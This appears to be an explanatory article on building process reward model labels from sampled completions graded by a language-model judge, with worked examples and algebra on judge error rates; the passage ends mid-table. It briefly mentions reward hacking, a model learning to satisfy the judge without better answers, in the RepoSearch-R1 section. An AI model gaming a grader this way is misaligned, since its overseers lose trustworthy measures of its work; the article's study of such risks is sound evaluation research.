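# Labeling reasoning steps by sampled completions when a language model grades the results

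## How sampled completions become step labels, and what a model judge changes

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, work through long tasks in steps, such as lines of a calculation, paragraphs of an argument, or calls to a software tool. Training such a model further, or picking the best of several attempts, requires a way to score what it wrote. Outcome supervision scores the finished result, while process supervision scores each step. A model trained on labeled examples to score steps is called a process reward model (PRM).

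People can label reasoning steps by hand, but this is expensive. A cheaper method has a language model complete the task many times from a given step and records how often the attempts succeed. Researchers developed this method for mathematics, where a program can compare each final answer with the known one. A research report or a tutoring session has no answer key, so a second language model has to judge whether each result is good enough. It sometimes judges wrongly, and these errors carry over into the labels.

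### Why label steps, and what it costs people to do it

A failing grade on a whole solution doesn't show where the error is. On hard problems most sampled solutions contain an error, so one more failing grade adds little information. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) argued that step labels help because they locate the error. Step labels also catch solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, which an answer check rewards. To test this, the researchers trained small reward models on the same solutions with different kinds of supervision, using a large process reward model in place of human labelers. The models trained on step labels picked correct solutions more often at every data size.

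That large PRM was trained on PRM800K, a data set of about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To qualify, labelers had to match the researchers' own labels on at least 75% of a 30-question screening test.

Harder material takes much longer to label per step. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mostly graduate-level annotators spent over 500 hours checking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad problems, or roughly 16 minutes a step including reviews. Experts also disagree. In *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three people looked for the first error in each of several thousand science and logic solutions. The team discarded about 15% of the solutions, and all three people agreed on 76.4% of those that remained.

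### The Math-Shepherd procedure on a small problem

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) removed the human labeler. They define a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They took this idea from Monte Carlo tree search, a method in which game-playing programs can rate a position by repeatedly playing the game out from it.

Take a made-up problem. A hall has 12 rows of 15 seats. Three rows stay empty and every other seat sells for $4. How much money comes in? The answer is $540. Suppose a model writes:

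1. 12 − 3 = 9 rows in use.
2. 9 × 15 = 125 seats.
3. 125 × 4 = 500, so $500 comes in.

Step 2 contains a slip (9 × 15 is 135). To label a step, the procedure takes the prefix, meaning the problem plus every step up to and including that one, and hands it to a language model called the completer. The completer writes N independent continuations, or rollouts, each running to a final answer. An exact checker, here a few lines of code, compares each answer with 540. Wang and colleagues used N = 8. Call the number of successes M, and suppose the counts come out like this:

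| Prefix ends with | M (of 8) | Soft label | Hard label | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 7 | 0.875 | positive | positive |
| Step 2 | 2 | 0.25 | positive | negative |
| Step 3 | 0 | 0 | negative | negative |

Math-Shepherd introduced two of the labels. The soft label is M/N, the fraction of rollouts that succeed, and the hard label is positive if at least one rollout succeeds. A third, the majority label, is positive if more than half of the rollouts succeed. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses the majority label where a model does the grading.

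In the example, two rollouts from step 2 recomputed the product and recovered. That was enough to give step 2 a positive hard label, so the hard labels put the first error at step 3, one step late. The lenient rule has still done best in practice with an exact checker. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried a range of cutoffs on 8 rollouts and found that PRMs got worse as the cutoff rose.

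Step 3 multiplies correctly but starts from a wrong number, and conventions differ on how to label such a step. Pandit and colleagues count any step that builds on a mistake as incorrect. *LSR-Ben* requires identifying only the first error, because it is often unclear whether later steps count as correct. Zhang and colleagues drop everything after the first step labeled zero.

Training a PRM on these labels is ordinary supervised learning. The model reads a prefix and outputs a score r between 0 and 1, and training pushes r toward the label y. With hard labels, the usual loss is cross-entropy, −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]. With soft labels, Zhang and colleagues used the squared error, (r − y)². Both losses are lowest when the score equals the average label for prefixes of that kind, so a PRM that fits its data well reproduces any systematic error in the labels.

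Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, divide the uses of PRMs into ranking or steering a model's attempts while it works, and supplying rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own outputs. Wang and colleagues did both. Step rewards from their PRM raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school word problems from 77.9% to 84.1%. The approach has since spread beyond mathematics. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) cites PRMs for web-browsing agents and also uses step scores as credit when training agents.

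### Step correctness, success rate and approval rate

It is easy to slide between three different quantities here:

- *Step correctness*: whether the step itself is sound, whatever happens afterwards.
- *Success rate* (v): the probability that a rollout from the prefix is truly acceptable.
- *Approval rate* (q): the probability that whoever or whatever grades the rollouts accepts one.

Human labelers try to judge whether a step is correct, while rollouts with an exact checker estimate v, the probability that a completion from that step succeeds. Zhang and colleagues draw the same distinction between a process reward model (PRM), which should evaluate the current step, and a value model, which predicts future success. They argue that training a PRM on rollout labels builds the principles of a value model into it.

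Step 2 is wrong but has a success rate above zero. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, give a real case in which a completer repairs an obvious error at step 6 and reaches the right answer. They also ran rollouts from 1,000 steps of PRM800K, and some steps that humans had marked wrong led to at least one success. A stronger completer would presumably repair more errors, and could push v for "9 × 15 = 125" close to 1 even though the arithmetic is still wrong. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) makes this dependence on the completer explicit by writing the label as a function of the model that does the sampling.

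In the opposite case, a step is sound but leaves a problem the completer cannot solve. For example, if a step correctly reduces an olympiad problem to a lemma that the completer cannot prove, all eight rollouts fail and the step gets a zero. *MM-PRM* (2025), which deals with mathematics problems that include images, argues for soft labels partly because a step in an ambiguous or visually complex problem can score low even when its logic is sound. Rubrics for judging steps directly can be written to avoid this problem. The one in *VersaPRM* (2025) allows the top rating for a logical step even if it leads in the wrong direction.

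The approval rate q can also differ from both step correctness and v. Suppose a model is writing a short account of the Congress of Vienna, and step 2 gives the opening year as 1812 instead of 1814. Every rollout keeps the wrong date, so none is acceptable and v is 0. A grader that misses the error might still accept six of eight, making q 0.75. Or suppose a coding agent picks an unusual but valid data structure. Every rollout ends in a working program, so the step is sound and v is 1, but a grader biased toward the textbook solution rejects half of them, making q 0.5.

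An exact checker makes q equal to v if "acceptable" means only that the final answer is correct. If the reasoning must also be valid, the checker will wrongly accept completions that reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning. Zhang and colleagues had people read solutions with correct answers and found flawed reasoning in a substantial share of them, with a larger share on harder problems.

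### Putting a judge in the checker's place

Rollout labels look most attractive where steps are hardest to judge on their own. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single agent action is not clear-cut and has to be estimated from eventual outcomes. But *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that Math-Shepherd's labels still depend on a known target. Many agent tasks have no such target.

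The obvious fix is to replace the check that the answer equals 540 with a language model, the judge, which grades the result as acceptable or not. Cutting, sampling and counting stay the same, but the count M now estimates q instead of v.

How far apart q and v can drift depends on two error rates. The false-positive rate α is the share of unacceptable results that the judge accepts. The false-negative rate β is the share of acceptable results that it rejects. Suppose people have checked 200 finished results, and a judge grades the same ones:

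| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Unacceptable | 20 | 60 | 80 |

Here α = 20/80 = 0.25 and β = 12/120 = 0.10, so Youden's index, J = 1 − α − β, is 0.65. J is the rate at which the judge accepts good results (90%) minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones (25%). A perfect judge has J = 1. At J = 0 the verdict carries no information about the result, and below 0 the judge accepts bad results more often than good ones. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses the same index for noisy graders in reinforcement learning.

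α is easily confused with the share of acceptances that are wrong, which is 20/128, or about 16%. Unlike α, that share changes with the mix of good and bad results even if the judge stays the same. A realistic overall pass rate is also weak evidence of a good judge. This judge accepts 64% of results when 60% are acceptable, but one that accepted 60% at random would match the true rate exactly and have J = 0.

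To fill in such a table, people must grade whole results, which also takes a lot of work. The human grading took roughly 800 hours for *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade computer-use agents.

### Choices in setting up a judge

Whoever sets up a judge can give it only the result or add a reference answer, a rubric (a list of criteria), or source material. References usually help. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), eleven judges averaged 79.1% accuracy with a strong reference and 72.3% without one.

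But the benefit depends on the task. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good items accepted and the share of bad items rejected, which equals (1 + J)/2. On questions with one correct answer, giving the judge that answer raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919, or J from 0.29 to 0.84. On sentences summarizing news articles, where many wordings are acceptable, a judge given a reference summary scored 0.552, no better than the 0.565 scored without any reference material. Giving the judge the article raised the score to 0.769.

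Open-ended rollouts are more like the summaries. Eight continuations of the same prefix will all differ, and a good one need not resemble the reference, so the judge's likely error is to reject a good continuation. Even on factual questions, *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found 66 overly strict verdicts and only 5 overly lenient ones among 624 answers graded against references, mostly because the references were incomplete. A judge with a reference is still not an exact checker. When *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones, judges often ignored them and relied on prior knowledge.

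The judge can return a verdict (yes or no) or a grade, say from 1 to 5. Verdicts are easy to count, while grades need either averaging or a cutoff, and raising the cutoff lowers α but raises β. A grade can carry more information than a verdict, but *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models without references and found that raw grades changed from run to run and bunched near the top of the scale, which makes it hard to place a cutoff. A compromise is to have the judge name the type of error and use a fixed table to assign the score. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* tried this in 48 comparisons. The systematic error of a five-point judge opposed the difference that human grades showed in 29 comparisons for one model and 21 for another. With error categories, this happened in only 4 comparisons for each model.

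The choice that matters most for step labels is probably how much of the text the judge reads. In Math-Shepherd, the checker never receives the line "9 × 15 = 125", so the line can affect its own label only through what the completer writes next. A judge that reads the whole text, as in the reference-free prompt of *VerifyBench* (2025) or the setup of Shen and colleagues, receives that line in all eight rollouts. If a rollout recovers and ends at $540, the exact checker accepts it, but the judge might reject it because the text still contains the error. The label would then better reflect whether the step is correct, which is arguably the goal. But the judge could also approve all eight rollouts because a wrong step sounds authoritative. In both cases, the error rates for this prefix can differ from the judge's average α and β, and the errors will tend to go in the same direction because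 every rollout contains the same line.

A judge shown only the final result doesn't see the step being labeled, as long as the result is separate from the steps, like a number, a booked ticket or a program that runs. But in an essay, the paragraph being labeled is part of the result, so the judge has to read it.

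## Published systems that grade completions with a model

Several research groups have replaced the checker with a model. In MAHALO, a system for training assistants on several goals at once, Shen and colleagues use the Math-Shepherd procedure almost unchanged to label steps in mathematics solutions by how engaging they are. Two other systems borrow only the idea of valuing a step by what comes after it. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) simulates the next few turns of a conversation to value an assistant's reply. *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepoSearch-R1, which explores a tree of possible tool calls to answer questions about code and has a judge grade the answers.

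| | MAHALO (engagement) | CollabLLM | RepoSearch-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | One reasoning step in a mathematics solution | One reply by the assistant | One thought, tool call and tool output |
| Rollouts | 8 per step | 3 per reply, at most 2 turns long | 8 per question, shared by all steps |
| Grader | Judge without a reference | Task metric, length penalty and judge | Judge with a reference answer |
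| Value of the step | Positive if more than 4 rollouts pass | Average score | Average grade, in six levels |
| Use of the value | Training a PRM | Ranking replies and rewarding the model | Steering the search |

### MAHALO and engaging mathematics

Shen and colleagues first needed a model to judge whether solutions were engaging. They had a model write four solutions to each of 50 competition problems, telling it to use intuitive explanations and relatable examples in half of the solutions and to stick to formal notation and necessary calculations in the other half. People labeled each of the 200 solutions as engaging or not. The team used these labels to calibrate Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight language model, which then agreed with the human labels 75.8% of the time.

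The score is modest for what looks like an easy test. The solutions were written in two deliberately opposite styles, which the judge's prompt describes in nearly the same words as the instructions used to generate them. Ordinary rollouts fall between these styles and are probably harder to judge. It is also unclear whether the team tested the judge on the same solutions it had used for calibration. For tutoring dialogues, where the judge graded prefixes without rollouts, the team kept a separate test set, and accuracy fell from 80% on the calibration samples to 66% on the new ones.

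Each step got eight rollouts and was labeled engaging if the judge approved more than four. This produced 11,800 step labels, which implies about 94,000 rollouts. The judge's instructions were to ignore correctness, so a wrong solution with a good analogy could pass.

The judge reads the prefix as well as the continuation, so what the label measures changes over the course of a solution. After the first step, the label mostly reflects the completer's usual style, because the completer writes nearly all of the text. Near the end, the eight rollouts share nearly all of their text, so the judge grades almost the same solution eight times. A dry step that follows a lively analogy can therefore get a positive label because of the analogy.

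Shen and colleagues trained a PRM on these labels, starting from Llama-3.1-8B, and report an evaluation accuracy of 92.5%. They don't state which labels they measured this against, but they almost certainly used labels from the rollout procedure, because their human raters graded only whole solutions. If so, 92.5% measures how well the PRM reproduces the procedure's labels, including the errors of a judge that agrees with people only three times in four.

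Even as a measure of copying, the figure is hard to interpret without the share of positive labels. If 90% of the steps had the same label, a PRM that always predicted that label would score 90%. The figure also depends on how the data were split into training and evaluation sets. Neighboring prefixes of one solution share almost all of their text, so a random split would put near-duplicates in both sets.

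### Who scored the rise in engagement

The team then used the PRM to guide a model as it wrote, keeping the highest-scoring of the model's five candidates at each step. The share of solutions rated engaging rose from 0.51 to 0.72, as measured by the same Qwen judge that had produced the labels.

The gain did not reduce accuracy, which rose from 68.5% to 70.1% on an exact answer check. But instructing the model to be engaging, with no PRM, raised engagement to 0.70. Combining the instruction with the PRM gave 0.90, so the PRM adds something the instruction doesn't, at least by the judge's standard. The team also trained a model on pairs of whole solutions that the judge had sorted by engagement. According to the appendix, this model scored 0.87 on its own. With PRM guidance, it scored 0.68 under the ordinary prompt and 0.91 under the engaging prompt. It isn't clear why the PRM would lower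 the score under the ordinary prompt.

Shen and colleagues also tested how much an unreliable PRM would matter. With probability p, they ignored the PRM's ranking and picked a candidate at random. At p = 0.5, engagement was still 0.60, and they concluded that the method tolerates a PRM with "coin-flip reliability". However, a system that follows the PRM half the time should keep about half of the gain, which would put engagement at 0.62, slightly above the measured result. Random picks also don't reproduce the errors of a judge that consistently rewards the wrong thing, which are more worrying here.

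As a further check, OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the solutions using the same instructions as the Qwen judge. It rated 81.1% of the unguided solutions and 89.9% of the guided ones as engaging, a gain of 8.7 points, compared with 20.5 points from the Qwen judge. The gain was smaller partly because GPT-4o rated more of the unguided solutions as engaging, which left less room for improvement. The share of unengaging solutions fell by similar proportions, 46% with GPT-4o and 42% with Qwen, which is decent evidence that the improvement isn't specific to one judge.

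One judge approved about half of the base model's solutions, and the other approved about four fifths. With a cutoff of four approvals out of eight, switching judges would probably change many of the labels.

In the human check, three people rated solutions to 100 problems from the base model and from the model trained on sorted pairs. They did not rate PRM-guided solutions or individual steps, so the check tests the judge but does not directly test the PRM. The raters differed a lot, calling 39%, 62% and 80% of the base model's solutions engaging. By majority vote, the share rose from 64% for the base model to 87% for the trained one. In the judge's ratings, it rose from 46% to 85%, a larger gain than in any one person's ratings.

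The judge agreed with the majority vote on 77% of the 200 solutions and disagreed on 46. Shen and colleagues don't report the judge's two error rates, but they can be worked out from these figures and the totals above. The majority called 64 + 87 = 151 solutions engaging, and the judge called 46 + 85 = 131 engaging. Since the judge approved 20 fewer, it must have wrongly rejected 20 more solutions than it wrongly approved, which makes 33 wrong rejections and 13 wrong approvals.

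| | Judge: engaging | Judge: not engaging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority: engaging | 118 | 33 | 151 |
| Majority: not engaging | 13 | 36 | 49 |

This gives α = 13/49 ≈ 0.27 and β = 33/151 ≈ 0.22, so Youden's index J is about 0.52. The table also gives a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.45, which matches the published value.

These averages obscure a difference between the two models. The judge approved 18 fewer of the base model's solutions than the majority did, but only 2 fewer of the trained model's. The rollouts behind the step labels presumably came from the base model. If so, the judge was probably too strict on them, and some steps that most people would call engaging wrongly fell below the four-approval threshold.

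### CollabLLM and the simulated user

A reply in a conversation has no natural finished solution to grade, so Wu and colleagues have GPT-4o-mini play the user and continue the conversation. They are concerned that scoring each reply on its own favors long answers that look complete, even when a short question would save time.

They value a reply by the average, over simulated continuations, of

task score + judge's score − min(λ × length, 1)

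where length counts the tokens (word fragments) in the conversation and λ sets how heavily to penalize them. The task score depends on the kind of work. For documents it is BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a target article. For code it is the share of tests passed, and for mathematics it is whether the answer matches the known one, as decided by a judge. The separate judge's score covers how interactive the assistant was. So the judge decides only part of the value, and in coding the rest comes from an exact check.

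Each value comes from three continuations of at most two turns. This takes much less compute than finishing the conversation, but the document or program may still be incomplete when the model grades it.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A immediately writes a program, wrongly assuming that the user also wants lowercase text and common words removed. Reply B asks about these choices first. A judge rating helpfulness prefers A. Based on the task score alone, both replies get zero, because A is wrong and B contains no program yet. With two or three turns of lookahead, B gets a much higher value, since the answers to its questions lead to a correct program.

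The comparison across reward types also supports simulating future turns. On the document task, models trained with one to three turns of lookahead generally did better on word overlap, length and interactivity than models trained on scores for the immediate reply. The comparison doesn't test whether three short simulations estimate the value of a particular reply correctly.

Compared with the same base model prompted to ask questions, the final training method improved everything, but the judged quality moved most:

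| | Task score, prompted | Task score, trained | Interactivity, prompted | Interactivity, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 35.0 | 36.8 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Code | 11.0 | 13.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Mathematics | 12.5 | 16.5 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

The judge's rubric gives top marks to an assistant that asks all the relevant questions, and the reward included a score for interactivity. A big rise in interactivity therefore partly shows that the model learned to meet the rubric's criteria.

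The simulated user is another source of error besides the judge. For documents, GPT-4o-mini plays the user, with access to the finished target article and instructions to be vague early in the conversation. Both make asking questions more useful. A real user with only a rough idea of what they want may not have the answer, so the simulation could overstate the question's value.

Wu and colleagues tested the trained model with real users, which makes their evidence on outcomes stronger than MAHALO's. They had 201 people write documents with one of three assistants over at least eight exchanges and rate their satisfaction, with no input from the simulated user or the judge. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the base model.

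The CollabLLM user study did not check the values that the simulation gave to single replies. Participants rated the interaction every three exchanges, which is close to the data such a check would need, but the team used these ratings to compare assistants. One participant complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already provided. A useful check would be whether the simulation gave replies like that a low value.

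### RepoSearch-R1 and a graded search tree

RepoSearch-R1 answers questions about a code repository, such as how to change what a text editor does when the user presses Enter. The model reads files and searches for keywords, one tool call at a time, until it writes an answer. A much larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, compares the answer with a reference drawn from a resolved discussion on GitHub and grades its completeness from 1 to 100. Li and colleagues then convert the grade into one of six levels: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

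The levels are coarse because a judge can't reliably distinguish a 45 from a 55. Both grades become 0.6. But rounding can amplify noise at the boundaries. A grade of 60 becomes 0.6 and a 61 becomes 0.8, so a one-point variation in the judge's grade becomes a difference of 0.2.

After each rollout, the search adds the grade to every step on the path that led to the answer. If n rollouts have passed through a step and their grades sum to G, its value is G/n, the same kind of average as a soft label. The search chooses where to go next by the score

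G/n + w √(ln n_parent / n)

where n_parent is the number of rollouts through the step before it. The second term favors steps that the search has rarely tried, and the weight w shrinks to a tenth of its starting value over the search.

The search runs only eight rollouts for the whole tree, and each step branches into at most two next steps. If the rollouts were divided evenly between two branches each time, each step at the first three levels below the root would get four, two and one, respectively. Most step values would then rest on one or two grades. Such rough values are adequate for choosing which step to explore next, but they would make poor training labels for a PRM.

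In Li and colleagues' system, the step values affect training only by influencing which attempts the search produces. During training, each complete attempt gets one reward, made up of the judge's grade and an adjustment of at most 0.1 in either direction for successful or failed tool calls.

RepoSearch-R1's average completeness score rose from 0.528 to 0.631 after 80 rounds of training. Search-R1, a reinforcement learning method that doesn't build a tree, took 120 rounds to reach its best score of 0.622. That 0.009 difference is small compared with the fluctuations in RepoSearch-R1's score, which fell to 0.578 at round 120 and rose to 0.621 four rounds later. The results therefore favor tree search mainly for its speed, and the evidence for that comes from only a handful of checkpoints.

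Li and colleagues used the judge's assessment of completeness as both the reward and the measure of success. They acknowledge the risk of reward hacking, in which a model learns to satisfy the judge without giving better answers, and recommend human review or several judges in future work. The reference answer gives some protection, though the judge's prompt includes a warning that this answer may be just one of many valid solutions.

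### Tree searches that use other signals

*LongDPO* (Ping, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses similar language for a different procedure. It builds a tree of passages for long documents, with four alternatives at each point. A Llama-3.1-70B judge rates each new passage from 1 to 5 on seven principles, given the text before it. The highest-rated passage that doesn't contradict earlier facts becomes the preferred training example, and a random alternative becomes the rejected one. The choice depends on the judge's rating of the passage itself, so it isn't a rollout label, even though it comes from a tree search. The trained model's average writing quality rose from 85.1 to 88.3, compared with 85.7 for ordinary preference training. GPT-4o did the scoring, so the evaluation at least used a different model from the labeling.

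When part of the result is a program, running it can replace some of the judging. *Optimizing Prompt Sequences using Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Based Optimization* (Yu, Bastian and colleagues, 2025) assigns values to steps in a plan by turning the plan into code and running it. The score depends on whether the program runs, respects the constraints and finds a good solution. On one benchmark of 242 problems, the average score was 9.47 out of 10 but only 78.1% of the solutions were optimal, so plans with very high values could still miss the best solution fairly often.

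Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenPRM*, use preference trees to build process reward models for open-domain problems, citing the lack of exact answers and the difficulty of getting step supervision. For creative writing, even the ranking of whole texts depends on the grading scale. *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (2026) tests seven frameworks, including SuperWriter. In one setting, SuperWriter came first on the HANNA scale, but on the WriteJudge scale it scored 0.23 points below a baseline that did no planning. A method that passed final grades back to the planning stage would therefore give planning more credit with HANNA than with WriteJudge.

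### Why a better model is weak evidence about its labels

MAHALO shows that rollout labeling with a judge can scale to thousands of steps, and that a PRM trained on the labels can improve the chosen metric. CollabLLM shows that a related method can produce assistants that real people prefer. Guided decoding can work well even with badly wrong labels, so these results don't show that the step labels were mostly right.

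Suppose the second step of a solution contains an analogy, and the judge tends to approve anything that follows it. Three candidates for the third step have true success rates of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, but a process reward model (PRM) trained on the judge's verdicts scores them 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. A majority rule would therefore label all three positive when they should be negative. The PRM still picks the best candidate, because all three follow the same analogy and their scores are inflated by the same 0.5. This improves the finished solution, but the labels would mislead anyone using them to find the weak step or to compare steps from different solutions.

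A PRM might raise the judge's score by recognizing one general style, even if it can't tell good steps from bad ones within that style. MAHALO's results with the engaging prompt are some evidence against this, because the PRM still helped after the prompt had set the style. But the same judge scored those results too.

A direct test would have people grade every rollout from a sample of prefixes and compare the resulting labels with the judge's. The same people could separately rate the step itself, which would show whether a disagreement comes from the judge or from valuing a step by its continuations. None of the three groups reports a test like this. Shen and colleagues collected human ratings of 200 solutions for calibration, and the same amount of grading would have covered 25 prefixes at eight rollouts each.

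## What judge errors do to the expected label

If we know a judge's error rates, we can use algebra to calculate what labels to expect from it, even without people grading the rollouts. These results are derived rather than measured, so the accuracy of each one depends on its assumptions.

### Soft labels keep their order but lose contrast

We assume the judge's chance of a mistake depends only on whether the finished result is truly acceptable, so α and β are the same for every prefix.

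A rollout can win approval in two ways. It may be acceptable, with probability v, and pass with probability 1 − β. Or it may be unacceptable, with probability 1 − v, and pass anyway with probability α. Adding the two gives

q = v(1 − β) + (1 − v)α = α + (1 − α − β)v = α + Jv

The expected soft label is therefore q, for any number of rollouts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues use the same equation in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) for the share of a model's answers that a judge marks correct. Gupta and Joshi use it for noisy rewards in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of grading errors in reinforcement learning.

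Take the seat-counting problem again, and treat the fractions 7/8, 2/8 and 0/8 as the true success rates. With the judge from the 200-result example (α = 0.25, β = 0.10, J = 0.65), the expected soft labels are:

| Prefix ends with | Success rate v | Expected soft label q |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.875 | 0.82 |
| Step 2 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Step 3 | 0 | 0.25 |

The order of the labels is still right, but the drop at the faulty step 2 has shrunk from 0.625 to 0.41, which is 0.625 × J. Subtracting one label from another cancels the offset α, so every gap between steps shrinks by the same factor, J. At J = 0 all steps get the same expected label, and when J is negative the order reverses. Rad and colleagues found that the sign of J matters in much the same way in reinforcement learning.

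The expected label now runs from 0.25 to 0.90 instead of from 0 to 1. It is too high when v is below α/(α + β) and too low when v is above it. Lee and colleagues derive this crossover, which is 0.71 for this judge, so most weak prefixes get labels that are too high on average.

This does no harm when a PRM is only used to pick the best of several candidate steps, but it can make a fixed threshold fail. A rule that discards steps scoring under 0.2 would discard nothing, because even a prefix with v = 0 scores 0.25.

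Judge errors can also reverse the ranking of two solutions when each is rated by the product of its step scores. Suppose solution A has steps with success rates of 1.0 and 0.2, and solution B has two steps at 0.5. The true products are 0.20 for A and 0.25 for B, so B ranks higher. With the judge's labels, the products are 0.90 × 0.38 = 0.34 for A and 0.575 × 0.575 = 0.33 for B, so A ranks higher. Rating each solution by its weakest step avoids this, since the lowest true score stays the lowest.

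### Hard labels get worse with more rollouts

If we also assume that the judge's verdicts on different rollouts from the same prefix are independent, the chance that it rejects all N is (1 − q)^N, so the chance of a positive hard label is 1 − (1 − q)^N.

For a hopeless prefix q = α, and the label should always be negative. With an exact checker it is. With a judge, the chance of a wrong positive is 1 − (1 − α)^N, which rises toward 1 as N grows. The table compares a hopeless prefix with one that succeeds a quarter of the time, using a fairly good judge with α = 0.05 and β = 0.10:

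| Rollouts N | Exact checker, v = 0 | Exact checker, v = 0.25 | Judge, v = 0 | Judge, v = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 68% | 19% | 70% |
| 8 | 0% | 90% | 34% | 91% |
| 16 | 0% | 99% | 56% | 99% |
| 32 | 0% | 100% | 81% | 100% |

With the exact checker, sampling more rollouts finds more real successes without reducing accuracy. With the judge, the gap between the two prefixes peaks at 58 percentage points at N = 7 and falls to 19 points by N = 32.

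The extra rollouts do harm because most of the labels they change were already correct. Suppose that half the prefixes are hopeless and the other half have v = 0.5, with the same judge. About 99% of the prefixes still labeled negative after eight rejections are hopeless. Another eight rollouts will turn some of these labels positive, and about 97% of those changes will be mistakes.

Wrong positives are especially a problem when the labels are supposed to locate the first error. If the completer never repairs a mistake, no prefix that contains it leads to a correct answer. Each of these prefixes has a 34% chance of a wrong positive at N = 8, so the first negative label comes half a step late on average. At N = 16 it comes 1.3 steps late on average, if the solution is long enough.

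To keep wrong positives on hopeless prefixes under 10% with eight rollouts, α has to be below about 1.3%. The judge's false negatives hardly matter by comparison. Even a judge that rejects 39% of acceptable results has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of rejecting all eight rollouts from a prefix that always succeeds. So the lenient rule that worked best for Zhang and colleagues with an exact checker looks like a poor default with a judge, unless the judge is very strict.

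### Majority labels move the cut-off

With many rollouts, the majority label comes down to whether q exceeds 0.5. Setting α + Jv = 0.5 and solving for v gives the success rate at which the label changes:

v = (0.5 − α)/J

The cut-off is 0.5 with an exact checker, and also with a noisy judge if α = β and both rates are below 0.5. When the rates differ, a lenient judge lowers the cut-off and a strict judge raises it. Two pairs of measured rates from Gupta and Joshi's survey show how far it can move. The third row uses the 75.8% overall accuracy of the engagement judge in MAHALO and assumes that its errors were equally common in both directions.

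| Judge | α | β | Majority cut-off | Hopeless prefix gets a positive hard label (N = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.336 | 0.162 | 0.33 | 96% |
| Strict | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.82 | 15% |
| Even-handed | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.50 | 89% |

The lenient judge would approve a step whose completions fail two times out of three, and the strict judge would reject one whose completions succeed four times out of five. With enough rollouts, every prefix is labeled positive if α exceeds 0.5 and negative if β does.

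The two rules therefore suit different judges. With the strict judge, a prefix that succeeds half the time has a 95% chance of a positive hard label, compared with 15% for one that never succeeds, so the hard rule separates them well enough to be usable. The majority rule would usually label the first prefix negative. The even-handed judge is nearly useless with the hard rule but works well with the majority rule.

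The method works best with the even-handed judge. This judge is wrong on almost a quarter of results, but combining eight of its verdicts produces a more reliable label. The rule that Shen and colleagues used, which requires more than four approvals out of eight, gives a positive label to a prefix that always succeeds 90% of the time and to one that never succeeds only 2% of the time.

This result is fragile because averaging over rollouts helps less for most prefixes, which are neither hopeless nor certain to succeed. A prefix whose completions succeed with probability v = 0.6 should get a positive label, but even with an exact checker it gets one only 59% of the time, because eight rollouts are a small sample and a tie counts as negative. With the judge, this falls to 48%.

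The other weakness is the assumption that the judge's errors are independent. If the judge makes the same mistake on all eight rollouts, the eight verdicts carry no more information than one, and a hopeless prefix gets a positive label 24% of the time. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an answer checker's failures had an intraclass correlation of 0.53 across eight rollouts, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The shared difficulty of the problem may explain part of that correlation. Using 0.53 in the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated verdicts, changes the best case from 90% and 2% to 75% and 20%. Those eight rollouts shared only a problem, while rollouts for step labels also share the prefix.

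Correlated errors do less harm to hard labels than independent ones. A hopeless prefix gets a wrong positive if the judge errs on any of the eight rollouts, so clustered errors mislabel fewer prefixes. In the same model, correlation lowers the chance of a wrong positive from 89% to 49%, which is still far too high. The table of hard labels therefore shows the worst case for a given α. Correlation does not change the expected soft label.

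### When the error rates depend on the prefix

All of these results assume that α and β are the same for every prefix, which is probably their least realistic assumption. A step that misleads a judge reading the whole solution raises α for that step's prefix, and the formula becomes q = α(prefix) + J(prefix) × v. Ranking steps by q is then no longer guaranteed to match ranking them by v, even if J is positive for every prefix.

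Consider a sound but plainly written step and a flawed step that sounds authoritative:

| | Success rate v | α | β | J | Approval rate q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound step | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.58 |
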